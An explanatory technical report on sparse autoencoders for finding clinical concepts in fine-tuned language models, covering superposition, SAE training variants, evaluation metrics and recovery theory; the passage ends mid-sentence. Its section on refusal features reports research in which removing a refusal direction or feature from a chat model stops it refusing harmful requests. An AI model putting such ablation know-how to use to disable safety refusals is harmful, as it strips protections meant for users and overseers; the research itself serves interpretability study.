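# Sparse autoencoder features for clinical concepts in fine-tuned language models

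## Hidden activations, fine-tuning and the idea of a monosemantic feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to help interpret a larger one. Here the larger network is a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For every piece of text, the model computes long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking at them. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few active *features* from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept that a person could name, such as the Arabic script, a bug in a computer program or acute kidney failure. A feature that responds to only one concept is called *monosemantic*.

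In medicine, a model that assigns a diagnosis to a patient's notes can reach the right answer for a bad reason, or make a mistake whose cause nobody notices. A list of named features would give a doctor something to check, but its usefulness depends largely on whether the names accurately describe the features.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A rare term such as "glomerulonephritis" is split into several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, which is a list of perhaps 512 numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information into a token's vector from other tokens (only earlier ones, in a model that generates text), and a feed-forward part, which transforms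 each vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where the first $\Delta$ is the update from attention and the second the update from the feed-forward part. The running sum is the *residual stream*. The name, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, comes from the fact that each layer adds to its input and does not replace it.

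In this report, an *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. In the earliest layers, the activation for "failure" in "acute kidney failure" holds little beyond the word itself. In later layers, attention has mixed in information from the preceding words, so the activation differs from that of the same token in "heart failure" or "failure to attend". The activations at the final layer determine the model's output.

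An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of $d$ numbers. The claim that kidney failure "is a direction" means that the model adds a multiple of one particular pattern to the activation whenever the text concerns kidney failure. A later layer can recover the multiple with a dot product, which multiplies the activation and the pattern number by number and adds up the results. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists four assumptions that SAE researchers make: the model computes many features of its input; each feature has one direction $d_i$; the activation is the weighted sum of these directions, $\sum_i f_i d_i$; and only a few of the weights $f_i$ are nonzero at any one time. The last three assumptions make up the *linear representation hypothesis*.

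There is decent evidence that concepts correspond to directions in vector space. In older word-vector systems, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Later studies found directions for the truth of a statement and for the latitude of a place. But the fit is rough. When Li and colleagues looked for similar parallelograms in the activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, most candidates were badly distorted until the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length.

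### How a general model becomes a medical one

A model gets its general abilities from *pretraining*, in which it predicts the next token (or, in some models, a hidden token) across a very large body of text. During this process, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer adds. *Fine-tuning* is any training after pretraining. Three kinds of fine-tuning produce medical models, and they differ in what the model has to learn.

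Continued pretraining trains the model on the same prediction task with new text. Meditron (2023), from the Swiss university EPFL, is Meta's Llama 2 trained further on medical papers and clinical guidelines. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a task using inputs with known answers. PLM-ICD (2022) was fine-tuned this way to assign *ICD codes*, which come from the International Classification of Diseases, to hospital discharge summaries. In the tenth revision, for example, N17.9 means unspecified acute kidney failure. The training examples came from *MIMIC*, a public set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. MedAlpaca (2023) is a Llama model tuned this way on medical questions. Newer models have surpassed all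 three, but the training methods are still in use, and many models go through more than one of them.

The codes in MIMIC apply to a whole hospital stay rather than to individual words in the notes, so they don't provide ready-made labels for checking whether a feature fires in the right place.

An SAE has a training of its own, separate from the model's, and this leads to three set-ups that the word "medical" tends to blur:

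- The SAE learns from medical text, but the model that it reads is a general one. A kidney-failure feature then reflects what the general model already held.
- The SAE learns from a general model, and researchers apply it to the fine-tuned version. This works only as far as fine-tuning has left the old directions in place.
- The SAE learns from the medically tuned model itself. It has no old directions to rely on, but every new model needs a new SAE.

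### What highlighted words leave out

In a discussion paper, *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, clinical researchers Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) consider what an investigator would want to know after a model recommended an unsafe drug. The model may have failed to use an allergy listed in the prompt, or it may have learned a false association from its training data, and each fault needs a different repair.

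An attention map shows how much weight the model's attention mechanism gave each word. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP alter the input, rerun the model and score each word by how much the output changes. Both give the doctor a text with highlighted words, which can show where the evidence was but not how the model represented it. If "discharge" is highlighted, the doctor cannot tell whether the model represented it as fluid from a wound or the end of a hospital stay. Highlighting "renal failure" in "no history of renal failure" likewise doesn't show whether the model took the "no" into account.

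Metzger and colleagues add that attention weights are known to be unreliable evidence of what drove the output, and they cite a medical-coding study in which attention highlighted irrelevant words. They also distrust the model's written reasoning, since it may be only the most plausible story. Features would represent the concepts that link the input words to the answer, such as a wound or going home. Metzger and colleagues argue for this approach without testing it in an experiment, and their claims are modest. Each SAE covers only one layer, and they regard its features as an aid to auditing that cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

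### Why single neurons will not do

Reading named features directly off a model's neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward part, would be the simplest method, but it mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from seeing it fire. Individual numbers in the residual stream are even less likely to work as named features, because no single number there has a special role. One could apply an invertible transformation to the whole space and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would produce the same outputs from different internal numbers.

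In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation: a model may store more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap a little. They called this *superposition*.

An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows how it works. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. Kidney failure points along (1, 0), pneumonia along (−0.5, 0.87) and hip fracture along (−0.5, −0.87). If a text concerns kidney failure alone, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with the kidney failure arrow is 1, and its dot product with each of the other two is −0.5. The two −0.5 values are *interference*. They do no harm here because a *ReLU*, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them.

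If kidney failure and pneumonia occur together, the activation is the sum of their arrows, (0.5, 0.87). The reading for each is 0.5, so both appear to be present at half strength. If all three concepts occur at once, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for a patient with none of them. The first of the two numbers changes with all three concepts, so it is polysemantic when read by itself.

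Superposition works well only for concepts that seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks that were given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

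These were toy networks, and the researchers found it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites some evidence of superposition in the early layers of a real language model. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so ordinary training favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded the group to stop trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and to look for monosemantic directions in trained models instead.

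### One claim in three strengths

"This feature is monosemantic" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

1. The texts on which the feature is most active share a theme.
2. The feature fires when the concept is present, and only then. "Only then" is its *specificity*; firing whenever the concept is there is its *sensitivity*.
3. The model uses the feature as that concept when it computes its output.

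A feature can meet the first and fail the second. Its twenty strongest texts may all concern kidney failure, while it also fires weakly on any abnormal blood test or does not fire for half the patients with the disease. It can meet the second and fail the third if it tracks kidney failure perfectly but no later layer uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes whether a feature's description predicts its behaviour from whether it identifies a computation that the model performs.

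### The founding results, 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from those neurons and examined one run with 4,096 features in detail. Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature's specificity was therefore good, but its sensitivity was less consistent. It missed several instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the researchers subtracted the first feature's contribution (an *ablation*), the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

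The group said it chose this feature because it is easy to test. Arabic script has a defined set of characters, so a program can mark every token as Arabic or not. A feature for kidney failure is harder to test because no fixed set of characters identifies the concept.

At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. They had a language model describe each feature and predict where it would fire from the description alone, then scored the feature by how well the predictions matched its activations. SAE features scored well above the directions from older statistical methods in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the last layer. Scores also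 varied between features. Among the first five in one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" below zero.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Until then, it was unclear whether the earlier results would hold in a large model. SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features were trained on the residual stream from the middle of the model. The model had already been fine-tuned, so this is a general-purpose counterpart of the third set-up above. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

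The strongest activations of the features they tested fitted their descriptions closely, but weaker ones fitted less well. The group had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity and left that for later work. To test how features affect the model's output, they held a feature for programming errors at three times its highest natural value while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The model never reaches such values unaided, so these results are better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it ordinarily does. The dictionaries were also incomplete. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

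Later work has made both the first and the third strength harder to establish. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, who edited an activation along a direction that tracked a concept and saw the answer change as predicted. But the edit worked through a pathway that was dormant until they intervened, so it did not show how the model normally reached its answer. The survey also reports a 2026 comparison by Heap and colleagues between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on models with randomised weights. In several of the settings tested, the two had similar average interpretability scores.

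## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

If superposition is right, an activation is a sum of overlapping concept directions. Identifying the concepts requires finding the directions, which are the same for every text, and their strengths, which change from token to token. An SAE estimates both from a large collection of activations. It is trained without labels, such as ones marking which tokens concern kidney failure.

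### Collecting activations

To train an SAE, researchers pick a model and a layer, run text through the model and save the activation for each token. The model's own weights stay fixed. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) ran about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, through two of Google's general-purpose Gemma-2 models and saved the activations at layer 20. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) also used medical text, 200,000 MIMIC notes, but ran it through models that had already had continued pretraining on MIMIC.

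Neighbouring tokens in a note resemble each other, so an SAE trained on them in order would adjust to one patient's kidney failure and then to the next patient's hip fracture. To avoid this, researchers mix activations from many documents in a buffer. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) filled their buffer with 500,000 tokens, drew random batches of 2,048, and refilled it whenever it was half empty.

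### From an activation to features and back

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$. In the simplest version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. The dot product of that row with the activation, plus the feature's bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives a raw score $z_i$. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and the result is the feature's strength. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction $d_i$, sums the results, and adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The directions make up the dictionary, and their number $M$ is its width. $M$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the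 activation, because superposition implies that the model represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions.

A small invented example has activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features: kidney failure along (1, 0), anaemia along (0, 1) and hip fracture along (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and the biases are zero. For the activation (1.9, 0.1), the raw scores are

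- kidney failure: 1.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9
- anaemia: 1.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- hip fracture: 1.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.8) = −1.22

The ReLU removes the −1.22. The decoder then adds 1.9 × (1, 0) and 0.1 × (0, 1), which gives back (1.9, 0.1) exactly.

But other strengths give the same reconstruction. In this dictionary, 0.6 of kidney failure, 0.8 of anaemia and 1.0 of hip fracture cancel out, so adding those amounts to the code does not change the reconstruction. Strengths of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.0 also give exactly (1.9, 0.1), but they describe a patient with three conditions. Reconstruction accuracy alone is not enough to determine which description is right, so the training needs a second criterion.

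### The loss and the price of a feature

That criterion is sparsity. The standard loss adds a penalty on the total strength of the features, known as the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a sparser code. With $\lambda = 0.2$, four candidate codes for (1.9, 0.1) compare as follows.

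| Kidney failure | Anaemia | Hip fracture | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The penalty rules out the three-condition description. Dropping the weakly active anaemia feature increases the reconstruction error by 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the code with one feature has a lower total loss than the code with two.

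In the last row, lowering kidney failure from 1.9 to 1.8 makes the reconstruction worse but still reduces the loss. This side effect is called *shrinkage*. An L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are, even when the SAE has picked the right ones. Minimising $(1.9 - f)^2 + 0.2f$ gives $f = 1.8$, which is the raw score minus $\lambda/2$. For features at right angles, the same subtraction gives the best strength for every score above $\lambda/2$, and the best strength for a lower score is zero. The encoder can produce these strengths with biases of −0.1. Weaker scores lose a larger proportion of their value. A score of 0.5 falls by a fifth, and any score at or below 0.1 disappears, whether it was noise or a real but faint signal.

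O'Neill and colleagues measure shrinkage with a factor $\gamma$, chosen so that dividing the reconstructions by $\gamma$ brings them as close as possible to the originals. An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$. In the example, the reconstruction (1.8, 0) gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.95.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. If the kidney failure direction were (2, 0), a strength of 0.95 would produce the same reconstruction at half the penalty, and the direction could keep growing indefinitely. Most SAEs prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two methods have the same best solutions up to scale.

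During training, the directions start out more or less arbitrary and are learned along with the encoder's weights and biases. After each batch, an optimisation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight, bias and direction would affect the loss, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. A direction that matches a recurring pattern lowers the error on many tokens, so directions gradually move towards such patterns. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which comes to about 24,000 updates.

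### What the variants repair

*TopK* removes the L1 penalty and with it the cause of the shrinkage. It keeps a fixed number $k$ of features for each token:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 1$, the kidney failure feature in the example keeps its full value of 1.9. Mu and Chen used $k = 64$ with a dictionary of 8,192 features. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much information it carries.

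*BatchTopK* shares the budget among the tokens of a batch. For $B$ tokens it keeps the $Bk$ largest scores overall:

$$f_{t,i} = \begin{cases} z_{t,i} & \text{if } z_{t,i} \text{ is among the } Bk \text{ largest scores in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the two best scores are 0.3 and 0.1 for the token "of", and 2.0 and 1.5 for "dialysis". With $k = 1$, TopK keeps 0.3 and 2.0. BatchTopK keeps 2.0 and 1.5 and leaves "of" with no features. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that the features in one patient's note don't depend on which other notes are in the batch.

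*JumpReLU* gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own, which it learns during training. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

Here $\|f\|_0$, the L0 penalty, counts the active features regardless of their strength. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the code that keeps kidney failure at 1.9 has a loss of 0.21, which is 0.01 from reconstruction error and 0.20 from the penalty. Lowering kidney failure to 1.8 raises the loss to 0.22, so shrinking the activation no longer helps.

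The trouble with a count is that it moves in jumps. Raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing for a token unless its score lies between the two, so the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, and the optimisation algorithm cannot tell which way to go. Averaged over millions of tokens, though, the count does fall smoothly as the threshold rises. A *straight-through estimator* exploits this by substituting an artificial slope that depends on the scores close to the threshold:

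$$\frac{\partial \|f\|_0}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$K$ is 1 if the score lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 otherwise. The first slope pushes the threshold up, since silencing a feature lowers the count. The second accounts for the effect on the reconstruction and pushes the threshold back down if the feature was useful. O'Neill and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. They also replaced the plain count with a quadratic penalty on the distance from a target count, which ranged from 20 active features per token to about 650 for their widest dictionaries.

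*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, deal with the organisation of the dictionary. In an ordinary wide dictionary, narrow features can crowd out a general one such as kidney disease. A Matryoshka SAE orders its features and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation unaided:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i \Big\|^2$$

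$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths. Mu and Chen used groups of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features, so the prefixes contain 512, 2,560 and 10,752 features. The first 512 features have to reconstruct the activation passably on their own, which favours broad concepts, and the later groups can add detail.

None of these repairs guarantees meaningful features. Raising $k$, the number of features TopK keeps active for each input, can even make the features worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. In a real model, nobody knows the right $k$. The survey also reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that comparing it with JumpReLU on the language model's predictions gave mixed results.

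### Features that never fire

The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so when a feature's raw score is negative, as with hip fracture in the example, a small change to its encoder weights leaves its strength at zero and the loss unchanged. That token gives the optimisation algorithm no information about the feature. If the score is negative for every token in the data, the feature is *dead*, and ordinary training cannot revive it. Dead features waste capacity, and they made up most of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

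One remedy for dead features is *resampling*. At intervals during training, Bricken and colleagues found features that had not fired for a long time and pointed them at activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. A revived feature fires at least on its new activation and on similar ones, and training can then adjust it further. Nelson and colleagues used an auxiliary loss, which gives dead features a training signal again by training them to reconstruct the error that the live features leave.

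The number of features counted as dead depends on how much text researchers check. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, counts a feature as dead if it never fires on a held-out set of 5,000 tokens. A feature for a rare disease might well not fire in 5,000 tokens of ordinary text but still work when the disease comes up. Similarly, if the waiting period before resampling is too short, resampling overwrites features that rarely fire along with useless ones.

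### Three measures of a reconstruction

Papers on SAEs nearly always report some of the following numbers.

*L0*, the average number of active features per token, measures only how short the code is. A person can read a code with 20 active features, but 650 is too many for a short explanation.

*Variance explained* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

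$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(h - \hat h)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

where Var adds up the variances of all the dimensions. It measures distance and takes no account of which differences matter to the model. It is also an average over all tokens. If a concept appears in one token out of 10,000, an SAE can miss it completely with almost no effect on the score.

*Loss recovered* comes closer to what the model uses. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model continue, and measure its average prediction error (CE, for cross-entropy). They compare this with the error of the intact model and with the error after replacing the activations with zeros:

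$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

Loss recovered can overstate how well an SAE preserves a model's performance, because the baseline, a model with its activations replaced by zeros, is nearly useless. Suppose that the next-token error is 2.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the SAE. Loss recovered is then 95%, yet the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next tokens has fallen by about a third. For a model that assigns diagnosis codes, next-token error is also the wrong measure, and the natural substitute would be the change in its code predictions.

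An SAE can score perfectly on variance explained and loss recovered even if its features mean nothing. For example, a dictionary could have two features for each number in the activation, one that fires when the number is positive and one that fires when it is negative. This dictionary would reconstruct every activation exactly, but its features would be the same uninterpretable coordinates that the SAE was supposed to replace. The problem would show up only in L0, because nearly half of the features would be active on every token.

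A low L0 makes the problem less obvious but does not remove it. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens matches much of the measured behaviour of one trained on 500 million. This does not mean that the features are reproducible. These measures are useful for detecting a bad SAE, but finding out what its features mean requires testing them individually.

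### Why sparsity might find the true concepts

The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that match concepts, even though the loss doesn't refer to concepts. Suppose that kidney failure lies along (1, 0), anaemia lies along (0, 1), and most tokens involve at most one of them. A dictionary with those two directions describes a kidney failure token of strength 1 with a single feature of strength 1. A dictionary with diagonal directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), can reconstruct the token just as well, but it needs two features of strength 0.71. Its penalty is 1.41 times as large, so training favours the true directions.

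The comparison reverses for a token that contains both concepts at strength 1, because the true directions need a total strength of 2 while the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) represents both with 1.41. The argument therefore works only if the concepts occur separately often enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction-based method can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

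Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions. Recovering those directions also requires that no two concepts occur together too often and that the directions be distinct enough to tell apart.

### When recovery is guaranteed

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) turned these conditions into a theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few true features with nonnegative strengths, that each feature is reasonably strong when present, and that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. They also limit co-occurrence. For any two features, the share of tokens containing the first that also contain the second must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of true features. Under these conditions, the data determine the features except for their order, their scale and any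 splitting of one feature into several.

They also proved that a training method finds the features by controlling the biases directly, so that each feature fires on a chosen fraction of the tokens. They describe this as the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which was about 6%.

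The limit gets stricter as the number of concepts grows. With 10,000 concepts it is 1%, and diagnoses that share a cause could easily exceed that in hospital notes. The guarantee for the training method also requires every feature to be roughly as common as the most common one, to within a slowly growing factor, so it may well not cover a rare disease. The proof is for a simplified SAE with fixed biases and random feature directions, so it shows that recovery is possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it for any SAE trained on a real model.

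Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what happens when several concepts are active at once. One of their cases has the same geometry as the three arrows at 120 degrees in the previous section. If kidney failure, pneumonia and hip fracture have true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the arrows sum to (0.3, 0.17). Because the concepts interfere with one another, the best SAE in their analysis detects only kidney failure, at a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

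The SAE can also change which concept appears strongest. For example, if two concepts with opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and an unrelated concept has a strength of 0.5, the SAE returns 0.2, 0 and 0.5. The weakest concept then appears to be the strongest. The first two values are too low because the opposite directions partly cancel, not because of L1 shrinkage, so removing the L1 penalty would not help.

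Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery of concepts is guaranteed only when the concepts are extremely sparse, so that an activation almost never contains more than one. They analysed an SAE with no biases or L1 penalty and with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Real SAEs are less constrained, so the result is more useful as a warning that recovery can fail than as a prediction of how often it does.

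Even with the right dictionary, the strengths may not be unique. In the worked example, (1.9, 0.1) is 1.9 of kidney failure plus 0.1 of anaemia. If negative strengths were allowed, it would also be 1.825 of kidney failure minus 0.125 of hip fracture. The theory of compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, has a standard condition that excludes such ties, the *restricted isometry property*. For every code $f$ with few active features and a dictionary matrix $D$,

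$$(1-\delta)\|f\|^2 \le \|Df\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|f\|^2$$

with a small $\delta$. In words, small groups of features behave almost as if they were perpendicular, so they can neither cancel out nor stand in for one another. Checking this for a large dictionary is infeasible, because the number of possible groups is astronomical. Mendoza-Smith proves a related uniqueness result for SAEs in which each direction uses only a few of the activation's coordinates, and presents it as a reason for the design that does not certify the SAEs in the experiments.

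Nelson and colleagues made the condition measurable by requiring it only for features that are active in the data, considering the codes of two tokens at a time. They call an SAE *identifiable* if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. They prove that an SAE is identifiable if reconstruction is good, their relaxed condition holds, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features for the same input. Agreement between runs is a modest requirement, since two runs could learn the same wrong feature.

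The results above describe the best solution, which training may never reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features were nested within others. Theory predicted that each SAE would either find the true dictionary or merge the nested features, but none did either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically lay 45 to 60 degrees from the nearest true ones, and the codes had about ten times too many active features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data very well with the wrong dictionary, though the runs covered only ten of the 165 combinations of settings in the planned experiment, and other settings may give better results.

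Dorrell's analysis offers a way to check a real SAE without knowing the true features. At an optimum of the L1 loss, no feature turns on only while another is active. A feature for acute kidney failure that fires only when a general kidney failure feature also fires is therefore unstable, and training tends to rearrange the pair. Features are stable if switching one off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. Mutually exclusive categories are also stable if their directions are perpendicular or if at least half of the tokens contain none of them. Dorrell found that real SAEs met these conditions on the dataset they were trained on but failed them increasingly on datasets further removed from it. This is a reason for caution about applying an SAE trained on general web text to discharge summaries.

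Nelson and colleagues found that an SAE's results on artificial data may not carry over to a real language model. They compared a standard TopK SAE with versions that allow negative strengths, add a penalty for violating the relaxed isometry condition, or refine the code in five steps instead of one. On artificial data with 4,096 random concepts, the version with all three changes had almost no reconstruction error, and its directions matched between runs with an average cosine similarity of 0.999, against 0.606 for TopK. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same version again had the lowest error, but its similarity between runs was only 0.797, the lowest of the four. The most stable version, at 0.873, reconstructed the activations less well than TopK.

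## How training text and random seed shape the dictionary

An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training assigns them to whatever lowers the loss most. A language model can therefore represent a concept that the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends strongly on how often it appears in the SAE's training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature for infectious mononucleosis would lower the loss by 2 each time it fired, and a feature for court citations would lower it by 0.1. If a million tokens of web text mention mononucleosis once and contain a thousand citations, the citation feature lowers the total loss by 100 and the disease feature lowers it by 2.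 If a million tokens of medical text mention the disease a hundred times and contain no citations, the disease feature lowers the total loss by 200 and the citation feature doesn't lower it at all. SAEs trained on these two texts would therefore learn different features from the same language model.

### Refusal features in a chat model

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this effect on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activations from the model's middle layer. They used 400 million tokens for each SAE, taken from the Pile (a large general text collection) for one and from LmSys-Chat-1M (a set of chatbot conversations) for the other. All other settings were the same.

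Kissane and colleagues looked for the concept of refusal. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a chat model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Because the direction comes from labelled examples and not from an SAE, the team could compare both dictionaries against it. They tried to rebuild the direction as a weighted sum of a few features from each SAE. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate it better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

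That chat feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the refusal. The closest feature in the Pile SAE was broader and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers then removed each feature's direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction.

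An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat tuning) with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the text mattered more than the version of the model. If the same holds in medicine, an SAE trained on a medically tuned model with general text could still miss clinical concepts.

Kissane and colleagues also measured how much variance each of the two chat-model SAEs explained on both kinds of text:

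| SAE's training text | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did about six points better than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. The study was preliminary and used one small model, with one SAE per combination.

Later work also found that SAE features depend on their data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that Gemma 2 features that track whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently to datasets from other domains. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which specialised sampling and a changed training objective helped SAEs capture rare concepts. But text can also be too narrow. A LessWrong commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare features for niche combinations of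 them.

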